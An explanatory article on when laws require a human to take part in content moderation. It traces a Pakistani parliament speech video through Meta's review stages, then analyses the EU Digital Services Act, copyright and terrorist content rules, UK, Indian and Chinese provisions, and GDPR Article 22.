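# Human review requirements in content moderation

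## Where people and machines decide in content moderation

Content moderation is the work of finding and acting on posts or accounts that break the law or a platform's rules. Platforms remove or hide posts, show them to fewer people, cut off their advertising income, or suspend the accounts behind them. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions because nobody could hire enough people to read everything. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes millions of posts and accounts every day, mostly automatically and often before anyone sees them, according to its *How technology detects violations*. Legislators, campaigners and users have responded by asking for a person to be involved. A human review requirement is a rule that a person must take part in the moderation process, and its value depends a good deal on the stage at which that person is involved and what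 they can do.

One Facebook post went through most of the stages of content moderation where a person can be involved. On 16 May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a video of a politician addressing parliament the day before. The arrest of former prime minister Imran Khan a week earlier had set off mass protests. The politician said conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged", according to the translation in Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). He likened the hangings to an ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to control the flooding of the Nile, and he counted himself among the guilty. Users shared the post about 20,000 times. Facebook's rules forbid threats of deadly violence, so a person or a machine had to decide whether this was one.

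### The life of a post

Checks can begin as soon as a user uploads a file. In the simplest check, hash matching, software computes a digital fingerprint of the file and compares it with those of known prohibited files. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), count hash matching among the older tools, which platforms have long used against child sexual abuse material and terrorist content.

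Matching is very good at finding copies but poor at telling when a small difference matters. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates this with three images. The first carries a false health headline, and the second is a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top. The third looks almost identical, but two changed words make its headline true. The software should catch the first two and leave the third alone. People can do this easily, but it is hard for software. People decide beforehand what goes on the list used for matching, which is unlikely to include a new recording of a parliamentary speech.

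For unfamiliar material, platforms use a classifier, a model that scores how likely content is to break a given rule. It learns from thousands of earlier decisions by human reviewers. At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses the score to determine whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team. Platforms commonly act automatically on very high scores, queue middling ones for human review and take no action on the rest. Between June and September 2023, Meta's systems flagged the Pakistani video 45 times as a possible violation, and each flag created a report that sent it for review.

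Users can report posts too, but a person doesn't always read the report. When Meta's software can analyse the content, Meta lets the software settle the report, with or without action against the post.

Front-line review is human review of flagged or reported content before the user makes any complaint. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), the ruling that closed the case, records that front-line reviewers looked at two of the 45 reports. One reviewer found no violation, while the other found that the video broke the rule on violence and incitement. The Board does not explain what happened to the other 43 reports.

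Two people had already looked at the video, and the adverse verdict might well have led to its removal if an ordinary account had posted it. It survived partly because the outlet belonged to cross-check, a Meta programme that gives posts from certain accounts an additional review, and it stayed up while it waited for that review. Meta's policy and subject experts then concluded that the video broke no rule, because a news outlet had shared a ten-minute speech to inform its audience and the talk of hanging was rhetoric. Meta told the Board that reviewers working at scale find it difficult to separate credible threats from heated language, and that its expert teams consider context in more detail.

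When a platform restricts a post, EU law requires it to send the user a notice, called the statement of reasons, which must disclose, among other things, whether the platform used automation. The user can then appeal to the platform through an internal complaint, and this may be the first time a person looks at the post. The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman note in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that the right to complain also covers decisions to leave content up. The Pakistani outlet had nothing to appeal, since its video never came down, but someone who wanted the video removed might have been able to complain under EU rules.

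Outside the platform, courts can review moderation decisions, as can out-of-court dispute bodies in the EU. These bodies are independent organisations certified under EU law, but their rulings do not bind the platform. Meta also funds the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that hears a small selection of cases from users and from the company. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* says that Meta is legally committed to carrying out the Board's rulings on individual posts but can disregard its broader policy recommendations. Meta must also consider whether it can apply a ruling to identical posts in a parallel context.

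Meta itself referred the Pakistani case to the Oversight Board. The Board sent the company 18 written questions, consulted linguists and regional experts, and invited the outlet to make a statement, but the outlet did not submit one. On 4 April 2024, eight weeks after the election, the Board upheld the decision to leave the video up. It reasoned that the post was news reporting, that the politician named no specific targets, and that political speech before an election deserved particular protection. The delay did no harm in this case because the video had stayed online throughout, but if Meta had deleted it, a ruling to restore it would have come too late for the election.

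### In the loop, on the loop, or only on paper

A human in the loop takes part in each decision before it takes effect or becomes final, as Meta's front-line reviewers and experts did with the Pakistani video. A human on the loop supervises the system and can step in, but does not see every decision. Staff who check a classifier's accuracy and adjust it when it makes errors are on the loop. So are the experts who train Meta's AI systems and monitor their performance, as described in the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). More of the work has become supervisory since Meta began handing front-line review to language models. By 2026, these models had replaced half of its human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

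Legal writers differ on who counts as "in the loop." *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law governs such arrangements, includes anyone who can intervene in a particular decision, even some people whom others would place "on the loop." The narrower usage is more helpful for moderation, because under the broader one a platform where a hundred people watch error rates could advertise a human in the loop just as a platform where ten thousand people read posts could.

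Crootof and colleagues also deliberately include people who cannot do the job, because laws often require a person without checking whether that person can do it. Review is nominal when a person confirms the machine's output without the time, information or authority to change it. An example is a reviewer who reads no Urdu, sees one frame of the video next to a high risk score and has a quota to meet. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and to look less hard for evidence against it, pushes even well-equipped reviewers toward confirming the output. If no person has real influence on the outcome, the decision is still solely automated, even if someone formally confirms it.

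Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which decision is being considered. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. If its task is to travel to the requested floor, no human is in the loop, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is. The Pakistani video can also be described either way. People made the final decision about it, so a person was in the loop. But if each of the 45 flags counts as a separate decision, front-line reviewers took part in two of them. Anyone who drafts a review requirement therefore has to specify which decision it covers, because otherwise the platform will choose.

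### Wrongful removals and missed violations

There are two kinds of moderation error. A wrongful removal, or false positive, is action against content that broke no law or rule. A missed violation, or false negative, is content that broke a law or rule and stayed up. For any given classifier, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, because a single threshold determines both.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 posts mention hanging politicians and 100 of them are real threats. Removing every post that scores above 0.9 catches 60 of the threats, misses 40, and takes down 50 harmless posts. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 catches 85 threats and misses 15, but if 4% of the 9,900 harmless posts also score above 0.7, the platform wrongly removes 396 posts. Because real threats are rare, even a small error rate on harmless posts leads to many wrongful removals.

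Platforms both raise and lower this threshold. In 2025, Meta tried to reduce mistaken removals by "requiring greater confidence" before acting on some violations, according to Social Media Today. Such a change is likely to result in more missed violations.

A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once, and in principle so can human reviewers. In the invented example, 371 posts score between 0.7 and 0.9, and 25 of them are threats. If the platform keeps automatic removal above 0.9 and sends only this middle band to reviewers who judge every post correctly, it ends up with 15 missed violations and 50 wrongful removals. This is the best case for front-line review because it assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. In practice reviewers can disagree, as Meta's two did after watching the same speech.

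Not everyone agreed with the experts and the Board. Khan (2024), in *Public Comment on Oversight Board Case 2023-038-FB-MR (Pakistani Parliament Speech)*, wrote on behalf of the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani rights group, that Meta should have taken the video down. Every published error rate depends on whose decision is treated as correct, and in this case Khan saw a missed violation, while the Board thought a removal would have been wrongful.

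### What the person is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons to want a person in an automated process, including accuracy, and they do not consider all nine admirable.

| Purpose | What the person is there to do | What that could mean in moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch errors, fit a general rule to the particular case, counter bias | Recognise that a call for hangings is a figure of speech, and reverse the removal |
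| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Switch off a classifier that has started deleting news reports |
| Justification | Give reasons for the decision | Tell the user which rule the post broke, and how |
| Dignity | Treat the affected person as a person | Hear the user before closing an account |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Answer for the decision afterwards |
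| Stand-in | Show that someone has responded to worries about automation | Be present |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Hold back a removal until someone has looked |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job in human hands | Remain on the payroll |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | Take the user's account of events and explain the outcome |

These purposes require different kinds of reviewers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who gives reasons must understand how the system reached the result, but does not necessarily need the power to change it. One who is there to take the blame may need neither. The same employee can therefore serve one purpose well and another not at all, so no one can judge whether a requirement works until its drafters have said what purpose the reviewer should serve.

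Whether human review succeeds depends on its goal, as a case from outside content moderation shows. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that accused people of benefit fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, and 44% were wrong when a human reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but taken at face value, human review made the accusations much more accurate. That would satisfy a legislator who wanted fewer errors, but not one who wanted to protect claimants from false accusations, because almost half of the reviewed accusations were still wrong.

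In their Verfassungsblog article, Griffin and Stallman consider which purposes of human review suit EU complaint procedures. They favour correction, justification and help for users. They reject job preservation because moderators' working conditions are so bad, and they doubt that a badly paid worker glancing at a post from the other side of the world serves anyone's dignity. Accountability matters less to them because EU law already regulates platforms' liability. Their argument about dignity is persuasive for much present-day moderation, but it is an objection to quick glances and bad pay. It has much less force against a trained employee who talks to a user before closing an account, and Griffin and Stallman themselves want human contact for people who could lose access to a platform altogether.

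### Duty, liability and reputation

A platform may put a person in the process for reasons that have little to do with any of these purposes. One reason is a legal duty. EU law, for instance, does not let platforms decide internal complaints solely by automated means. Another is a liability incentive, where no rule requires a person but the company expects to avoid or shift legal responsibility if a person made the decision. Crootof and colleagues point out that this incentive exists even where the person has no effective means of changing the outcome, so it can encourage nominal review as much as effective review. A third reason is reputational pressure from users, advertisers, journalists and campaigners. EFF asked in July 2026 that human moderators decide all appeals, but it cannot fine a platform that declines, so the request's influence depends on how much the platform cares about the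 criticism.

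## Finding the platform laws that require a human reviewer

Few laws expressly require a person to take part in content moderation, and most that do concern complaints or the supervision of automated tools. A platform can usually remove an ordinary post without human review. Whether a requirement applies depends on the type and size of the service, the content at issue and the stage of the process. For example, a company may have to put people in charge of its terrorism filter but have no similar duty for its spam filter until a user complains.

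Most of the clauses that explicitly require a human reviewer are European. Enarsson (2025) compared the EU's main moderation rules in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?* and concluded that they effectively require a mix of automation and human oversight, but rarely state a need for human judgement of context. The rules rely heavily on disclosure, which leaves it partly to users to request human review.

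### First decisions under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's general law on online services, and it has applied to platforms of every size since February 2024. Its duties increase with the size and role of the service. The heaviest apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. The Commission added Roblox and Reddit to the list in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a running summary of the law.

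No article of the DSA requires a person to take part in the first decision. A classifier can delete a post on upload, and software can accept or reject a user's report without anyone reading it. Articles 14 to 17 require companies to disclose what they do.

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every intermediary service to describe its moderation methods in its terms and conditions, including "algorithmic decision-making and human review". A search of the Act for "human review" will find this article, but it only requires a company to describe whatever review it has. Article 15 requires a yearly public report on moderation, including the purposes of any automated tools and indicators of their accuracy and error rate. Micro and small companies are exempt from this report. Under Article 16, a hosting service, which stores material for its users, must tell anyone who reports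 illegal content if software handles the report. Under Article 17, a hosting service's statement of reasons must include "information on the use made of automated means in taking the decision".

The Act also requires platforms to enforce their terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. A rich company arguably isn't diligent if it lets a classifier judge satire in a language the classifier handles badly. But the company could answer that criticism by building a better classifier, so the standard doesn't necessarily require a human reviewer. Article 42 requires very large platforms to publish the number of people they assign to moderation for each official EU language, along with those people's qualifications. Reporting no moderators for Maltese would be embarrassing, but the article sets no minimum.

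Article 12 of the Act concerns customer contact, though it is easy to mistake for a review requirement. Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a law firm's copy of the Act, gives the wording, under which the means of contact "shall not solely rely on automated tools". In a survey for ACM, the Dutch consumer and markets authority, 35% of platform users had tried to contact a platform and found they could do so only through an automated system such as a chatbot.

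A Dutch case shows what these clauses give a user. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, an entrepreneur and doctoral student, criticised the European Commission in a post on X, and X hid his account from search suggestions without telling him. According to the English text of the judgment from Global Freedom of Expression (2024), X's representative wrote in January 2024 that the post had triggered a temporary restriction and that a further investigation had found no violation. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that the court found X had breached Article 12 by designating no single contact point and Article 17 by not telling Mekić it had hidden his account. These articles entitled him to a point of contact and an explanation, but not to have a person look at the post before X hid his account.

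The DSA's risk rules can also push very large platforms to use human reviewers. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, if necessary by changing how they moderate. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists "adequate training and resources to human reviewers" among possible remedies. If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The suggestion concerns one company and one kind of content, and it would not require a person to review every advertisement. Still, a very large platform could face demands about its reviewers that are not in the text of the Act.

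### Terrorist content, copyright and the press

The terrorist content regulation of 2021 comes closest to requiring human review at the first decision. Its Article 5 applies to a hosting service once a national authority has found it exposed to terrorist content, for instance because the service has received repeated removal orders. The service must then take protective measures, but it can choose which ones and need not use automated tools. If it uses technical measures, Article 5(3) requires safeguards against mistaken removals, and specifically mentions "human oversight and verification".

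A platform could provide oversight by monitoring error rates, but the word "verification" suggests that a person checks individual results. The regulation does not set a number. Checking every copy of a known execution video would achieve little, but a war reporter's footage that a classifier has flagged for the first time probably needs human review. The regulation is best read as requiring people to verify some results, and more where the tool is less reliable. A platform that never reviews any removals would have trouble defending itself under this article.

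Copyright law has a clearer clause, but it applies later in the process. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive covers services, such as YouTube, that store large amounts of copyright-protected material uploaded by users and organise and promote it for profit. These services are liable for unlicensed uploads unless they make sufficient efforts to obtain licences and block infringing material, which in practice pushes the largest services towards automated filters. Filters can find a song in a video but are poor at recognising parody or quotation. Article 17(9) therefore gives users a complaint procedure, and decisions to block or remove their uploads "shall be subject to human review".

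Poland asked the Court of Justice of the EU to strike down the filtering rules as a threat to free expression. In its 2022 judgment in case C-401/19, the Court upheld them, partly because of their safeguards. These include a complaint procedure with human review, which protects users whose lawful uploads a platform blocks by mistake. However, the Court said that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression, even if users can appeal to a human reviewer.

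Because this is a directive, national laws put it into effect, and a platform has to check those too. Germany's 2021 act on the copyright liability of upload platforms requires "impartial natural persons" to decide complaints, a phrase that is hard to interpret as including software.

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, protects news outlets from very large platforms. An outlet can declare itself to the platform as an independent media service. If the platform then wants to suspend the outlet's service or restrict its content for breaking the platform's terms, it must normally give its reasons first and allow 24 hours for a reply. It must also give the outlet's complaints priority.

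The words "human review" in Article 18 apply to the outlets, which must declare that they don't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. The article doesn't expressly require the platform to use a person. Software could send the reasons, wait a day and process the reply. Another duty in the article would be harder to automate. A platform must hold a "meaningful and effective dialogue" with an outlet that complains of repeated unjustified restrictions, and using a chatbot for this would carry considerable legal risk.

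### The dispute over Article 20(6)

The most important human review clause for ordinary users is in Article 20 of the DSA. The article applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that make users' content available to the public, but exempts micro and small companies. For six months after a decision, users can complain free of charge about removals, demotions, suspensions, lost advertising income or a refusal to act on a report. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and must send the user an answer with reasons.

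Article 20(6), as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, sets two conditions for these decisions. Platforms must put them under the "supervision" of suitably qualified staff, and must take them "not solely on the basis of automated means".

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2024) reads the clause as giving each complainant a human reviewer, and tells users that qualified people decide the complaint. Griffin and Stallman, however, argue in a Verfassungsblog article that people must supervise the complaint system as a whole but need not examine every complaint. Which reading is correct affects whether a platform hires thousands of reviewers or a few dozen experts.

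The textual argument begins with the word "supervision". Qualified staff might supervise decisions that software makes, just as a head chef supervises meals that other people cook. The argument also relies on Recital 58, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which describes complaint-handling systems that are "subject to human review where automated means are used". That phrase applies human review to the systems, and the recital does not say that each complaint must have it.

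This is a clever reading of the recital, but the same grammatical test counts against it in Article 20(6) itself, where the subject is "the decisions", meaning the reasoned answers that individual users receive. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Also, if expert supervision of the software were enough to stop a decision being solely automated, the second condition would add nothing to the first. The Commission's 2020 proposal contained only the "not solely" condition. The final text kept it and added the requirement for qualified staff, which looks more like a second safeguard than a replacement for the first.

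A comparison with copyright law gives some support to Griffin and Stallman's reading. In 2019 EU legislators explicitly made removal decisions subject to human review. They could have copied that clause into Article 20 three years later but did not. They may have wanted to give platforms more freedom, or they may have reached a compromise in late negotiations without anyone thinking very hard about the difference.

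#### The practical argument

Griffin and Stallman put more weight on what would happen if people had to review everything. They point out that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. They quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who thinks that reviewing even the appealed fraction of platforms' decisions would require "an impractically large workforce".

More recent figures allow a rough test of this claim. Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work* counts 45.3 million internal complaints with a disclosed outcome across the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. Google Search reported another 17.8 million without outcomes. If each reviewer spends 700 hours on complaints in half a year, handling the 45.3 million at two minutes each would take about 2,200 reviewers across all the platforms. At ten minutes each, it would take about 10,800, or about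 15,000 with Google Search included.

Griffin and Stallman estimate that Facebook alone has 15,000 moderators worldwide. Platforms count complaints in different ways, and they would need extra staff to cover every language and sudden peaks, so these estimates could be well off. Still, they suggest that the largest companies could review complaints individually, though it would be expensive. Reviewing every first decision would be far harder, but nobody reads Article 20 as requiring that.

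A better objection is that the reviews may be poor. Moderators already work to strict quotas, and Griffin and Stallman expect that heavier workloads would produce more rubber-stamping. They also find it remarkable that the DSA, if it really depends on these workers, regulates almost nothing about their pay, training or conditions. The two-minute review in the calculation above is affordable because it is so short, and it may well be a review in name only.

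However, this objection has less force against the individual reading than it first appears. Nominal review leaves a decision solely automated, so a platform that relied on it would not meet the requirement under the individual reading either. Griffin and Stallman have shown that a cheap version of individual review would be worthless, but a company could respond by paying for a better one.

#### Judging systems instead of posts

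Douek gives the fullest case for system-level supervision in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She argues that lawmakers picture moderation as a kind of court, in which a moderator applies a rule to a post and the user can appeal. That picture leaves out most of the choices that determine what people can say online, such as how a company sets its classifiers' thresholds and how it divides its staff between languages. Some errors are certain at the scale of these platforms, so a company has to choose which errors to make and how many. Individual appeals come too late to influence that choice, and only some users file them.

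The earlier example of posts about hanging politicians illustrates her point. Lowering the removal threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 caused 346 more wrongful removals. If 30 of those users complained and a careful person read every complaint, the platform would restore 30 posts. Someone who noticed the pattern and raised the threshold again could restore all 346 and prevent similar removals, but the platform would miss more real threats. Douek therefore wants regulators to look at how platforms organise moderation. Her proposals include separating the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or government relations, keeping records of decisions, and auditing the results.

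Griffin and Stallman propose a similar approach to Article 20. Policy experts would review statistically representative samples of decisions, and a smaller, better-paid workforce would give detailed feedback on them. The software would have to show these reviewers what triggered a flag. If the software confused news about terrorism with recruitment propaganda, they could identify the features that distinguish the two and correct the training data. With copyright filters, they would look for faults in the reference database that repeatedly produce the same wrong match. Staff would also watch for organised groups that abuse the complaint procedure. People who lose all access to a platform would generally still get human contact.

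This would probably improve moderation more than millions of hurried second reviews would. Regulators could also inspect it more easily, because sample sizes, error rates and staff qualifications are easier to check than what a reviewer was thinking. But it leaves unresolved what happens to complainants whose cases are not in the sample.

Suppose software decides a million complaints and experts recheck 1,000 of them at random. If they find 100 mistakes, the platform knows that roughly a tenth of its answers are wrong, give or take two percentage points. That is a good estimate of the error rate, but about 100,000 people have received a wrong answer, and the experts have found only 100 of them. Much of this objection would disappear if the platform promptly repaired the software and ran all the complaints again, but nothing in Griffin and Stallman's proposal guarantees that it would.

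#### The human rights case for individual review

International human rights bodies have tended to focus on users' complaints. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended that companies using AI provide human review and remedies for all users' complaints. He was concerned partly with accuracy, since automated tools struggle with context and with variations in language and culture. He was also concerned with accountability, because people whose rights a system has harmed should be able to get a remedy, and a human check makes it harder for the company to treat the system's output as final. His successor, Irene Khan, has stressed the importance of human involvement where context is critical, as in armed conflicts.

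In the same year, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a recommendation on internet intermediaries. It called on companies to ensure "human review where appropriate" because automated tools had a limited ability to assess context. Under the recommendation, every complaint remedy should also allow an impartial and independent review. The words "where appropriate" give companies considerable discretion, and neither the UN reports nor the recommendation is binding on platforms.

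The accuracy argument is also weaker now. Both texts date from a time when moderation software could barely interpret a sentence, and language models are now much better at understanding context. If a model judged complaints more accurately than the available reviewers, Kaye's first reason would favour the model. His second reason would still hold, because the right to a remedy belongs to each person, and a lower average error rate does not provide a remedy to someone whose account was wrongly removed. Article 20 fits this view, since it requires the platform to reverse every unjustified decision, however few there are.

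On balance, the individual reading fits the text better, but system-level supervision is better for finding out why decisions go wrong. A platform can do both by having a person with power over the outcome take part in each complaint and having experts study samples. It need not review identical complaints one by one. If a faulty entry in a hash list takes down the same harmless picture for 10,000 people, one reviewer can decide all of their complaints together, and a person will still have taken part in each decision. A platform that lets software reject complaints without human involvement is relying on a court to prefer Griffin and Stallman's reading.

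### What regulators and courts have done with Article 20

Regulators have so far focused much more on whether users can complain properly than on who reads the complaint. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users could neither explain why they were appealing nor attach evidence (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

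Meta offered changes, and on 30 November 2026 the European Commission made them binding. Users will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to make the changes. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* presents them as a way to help users exercise their rights and does not mention human review.

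A text box is an improvement, especially for someone trying to prove that an account is theirs, but it makes it more important to know who will read what users write. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that Martha Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship and had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026. The Commission told netzpolitik.org that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. It can open new proceedings, but it had none open on Meta's moderation and complaint procedures in early December 2026.

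Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is investigating X, which has its EU headquarters in Dublin. It opened the case on 12 November 2025 after a complaint from a user and information from HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Digital Policy Alert's *Coimisiún na Meán opened investigation into X over alleged non-compliance* lists three questions under investigation, none of which concerns human review: whether people can appeal when X refuses to remove content they have reported, whether X tells them the outcome and their right to appeal, and whether the complaint system is easy to use. X went to court over the regulator's handling of user complaints and lost in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026).

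Users have won some cases, but without getting a clear answer on Article 20(6). A Greek court ordered Meta to reactivate a woman's Facebook and Instagram accounts. She said that Meta had allowed her only a standard objection and had rejected it without explanation, according to Proto Thema's *Greek court orders Meta to reactivate users Facebook and Instagram accounts* (2025). A Belgian court found that Meta had shown human intervention for only one sanction, but the European Audiovisual Observatory places that finding under data protection law.

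Peers, whose summary runs to October 2026, writes that EU case law has yet to clarify whether individuals can sue platforms for breaching the DSA. Someone who suspects that software alone rejected their complaint can complain to the national regulator or go to an out-of-court dispute body, but might not succeed before a national judge. Platforms have little official guidance on what "not solely" means in Article 20, and those that prefer the cheaper reading have not had to defend it.

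### The United Kingdom, India and China

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 contains no general requirement for human review. Providers must have systems for dealing with illegal content and complaint procedures that lead to "appropriate action", but the Act does not require a person to take that action. Section 192 lists factors that affect how a provider should judge content, including whether human moderators, automated systems or both together make the judgement, so Parliament expected that software would sometimes decide alone.

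Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, publishes codes of practice that explain how services can meet their duties under the Online Safety Act. A provider that follows the recommended measures counts as complying with the corresponding duties, though it may choose other measures that also meet them. Ofcom's first illegal content code for services where users share content took effect in March 2025. It recommends that large or riskier services give their moderation teams enough resources and train the people in them. A service could use software for much of its moderation and still follow these recommendations.

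The code is more specific about automated detection of child sexual abuse images. Services that use hash matching under the code should have human moderators check an appropriate proportion of the matches. For appeals, the code recommends that larger and riskier services set targets for speed and accuracy. When prioritizing appeals, they should consider whether software made the original decision and how often it produces false positives. This sensibly directs attention to doubtful removals, but it does not give users a right to human review. Ofcom proposed additions in June 2025, including having human moderators available whenever users can livestream, so providers should check the latest version before relying on the 2025 text.

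India's IT Rules of 2021 require human supervision of automated moderation tools. Rule 4(4) applies when a social media service with at least 5 million registered users in India uses automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, or exact copies of certain material it has already removed. The service must provide "appropriate human oversight", including a periodic review of the tools that considers accuracy, fairness, bias, privacy and security. This is close to what Griffin and Stallman want for Europe, but the Indian rule makes the requirement explicit. A platform could comply without anyone looking at the particular image that led to action against a user.

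When such a service removes certain content on its own initiative, a separate provision, Rule 4(8), requires it to give the user a reasonable opportunity to dispute the removal. The service's resident grievance officer must oversee how it resolves these disputes. The officer is a named person, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but the rule does not require the officer to read each dispute.

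In January 2019, the China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, issued a standard for short-video platforms that, unusually, links the number of reviewers to the number of videos. Platforms must review all videos, along with their titles and comments, before showing them. In principle, they should also employ at least one reviewer for every 1,000 new videos they show each day. The standard is not a statute, but binding rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since 2020, also require platforms to employ professional staff in proportion to their services.

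A staffing ratio is much easier to check than the quality of review, but it does not ensure that a person watches each video. If 1,000 reviewers divided a million videos and each worked an eight-hour day without a break, they would have about 29 seconds per video, so the platform would still need software to do most of the sorting. The ratio also has a different purpose from the European complaint rules. Chinese reviewers are there largely to stop forbidden material from appearing, so adding more of them will not necessarily reduce wrongful removals.

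The table sets out the clauses by the stage at which they apply. "Every case" means every decision or complaint at that stage.

| Law | Stage | Operative wording or duty | Does every case need a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 14 to 17 | First decision and notice to the user | Disclose "algorithmic decision-making and human review" and any use of automation | No |
| DSA, Article 12 | User contacts the service | "shall not solely rely on automated tools" | No, but users need a means of contact that is not purely automated |
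| DSA, Article 20(6) | Internal complaint | "not solely on the basis of automated means" | Disputed; the text favours yes |
| Terrorist content regulation, Article 5(3) | Automated detection and removal | "human oversight and verification" | No fixed share, but people should verify some results |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | Complaint about a blocked or removed upload | "shall be subject to human review" | Yes, once the user complains |
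| Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Before restricting a declared news outlet, and on its complaint | Reasons first, normally 24 hours to reply, priority for complaints | Not expressly |
| UK Online Safety Act and Ofcom's 2025 illegal content code | Detection, moderation and appeals | Resources and training; human checks on a proportion of hash matches | No |
| India, IT Rules, Rule 4(4) | Supervision of automated detection | "appropriate human oversight" with periodic review | No |
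| China, 2019 short-video standard | Before publication | At least one reviewer per 1,000 new videos a day, in principle | All videos need review, but not expressly by a person |

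## Testing a moderation decision against data protection law

A platform can comply with the Digital Services Act and still break data protection law by letting software make moderation decisions alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts automated decisions that have serious consequences for a person. Courts in Amsterdam and Ghent have applied it to social media accounts, although the article does not mention content moderation and the preamble's examples are refused credit applications and online recruitment.

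In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU set out three conditions that must all be met for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. A moderation decision that meets all three is allowed only under one of the article's exceptions. The Court called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so a platform has to comply even if no user objects.

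The GDPR protects only natural persons, so a freelance journalist whose page loses half its readers can rely on Article 22, but a publishing company in the same position cannot.

### What counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a score for a woman who had applied for a loan, and the lender turned her down. The agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court disagreed, holding that a score is already a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Otherwise an agency could escape the article by describing its score as mere preparation.

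Removing a post or suspending an account is clearly a decision, so the SCHUFA ruling matters more for the scores that lead up to one. If a small forum bans everyone whom an outside vendor's classifier marks as a likely predator, the vendor may be making automated decisions too, even though the forum carries out the bans. The same reasoning could apply when a platform's own reviewers nearly always follow the classifier. The Court did not consider that situation, but the risk of evading the law is much the same.

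Demotion is a less obvious case, because a platform can claim that it merely ranked a post lower. That defence is risky. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026. In them, the Board does not rule out that showing someone particular content through a recommender system, the software that selects and orders posts, is a decision under Article 22 in cases with serious consequences for individuals.

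### When a person's involvement is real

In October 2023, X hid the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur, from search. He had posted a link to a news report on EU plans to scan private chats, and the post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system flagged the post and restricted his account. In the dispute that followed, X told the court that this was not an automated decision because people had set the system's parameters.

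The Amsterdam District Court rejected the argument that setting a system's parameters counts as human involvement in its decisions (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). It did so on 4 July 2024, a day before the ruling on Mekić's claims under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Under that argument, Article 22 would never apply, since people set the parameters of every system. The court looked only at the decision to restrict Mekić's account, in which nobody had taken part. It held that human involvement requires a person to assess the restriction, have the authority to change it, and consider all the relevant information.

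A human on the loop therefore does not satisfy Article 22. A team that tunes the classifier every week may greatly improve it, but each restriction the classifier imposes is still solely automated. A later review does not change whether the original decision was automated. X lifted Mekić's restriction on 16 October after a further review, but the court still treated the original decision as automated.

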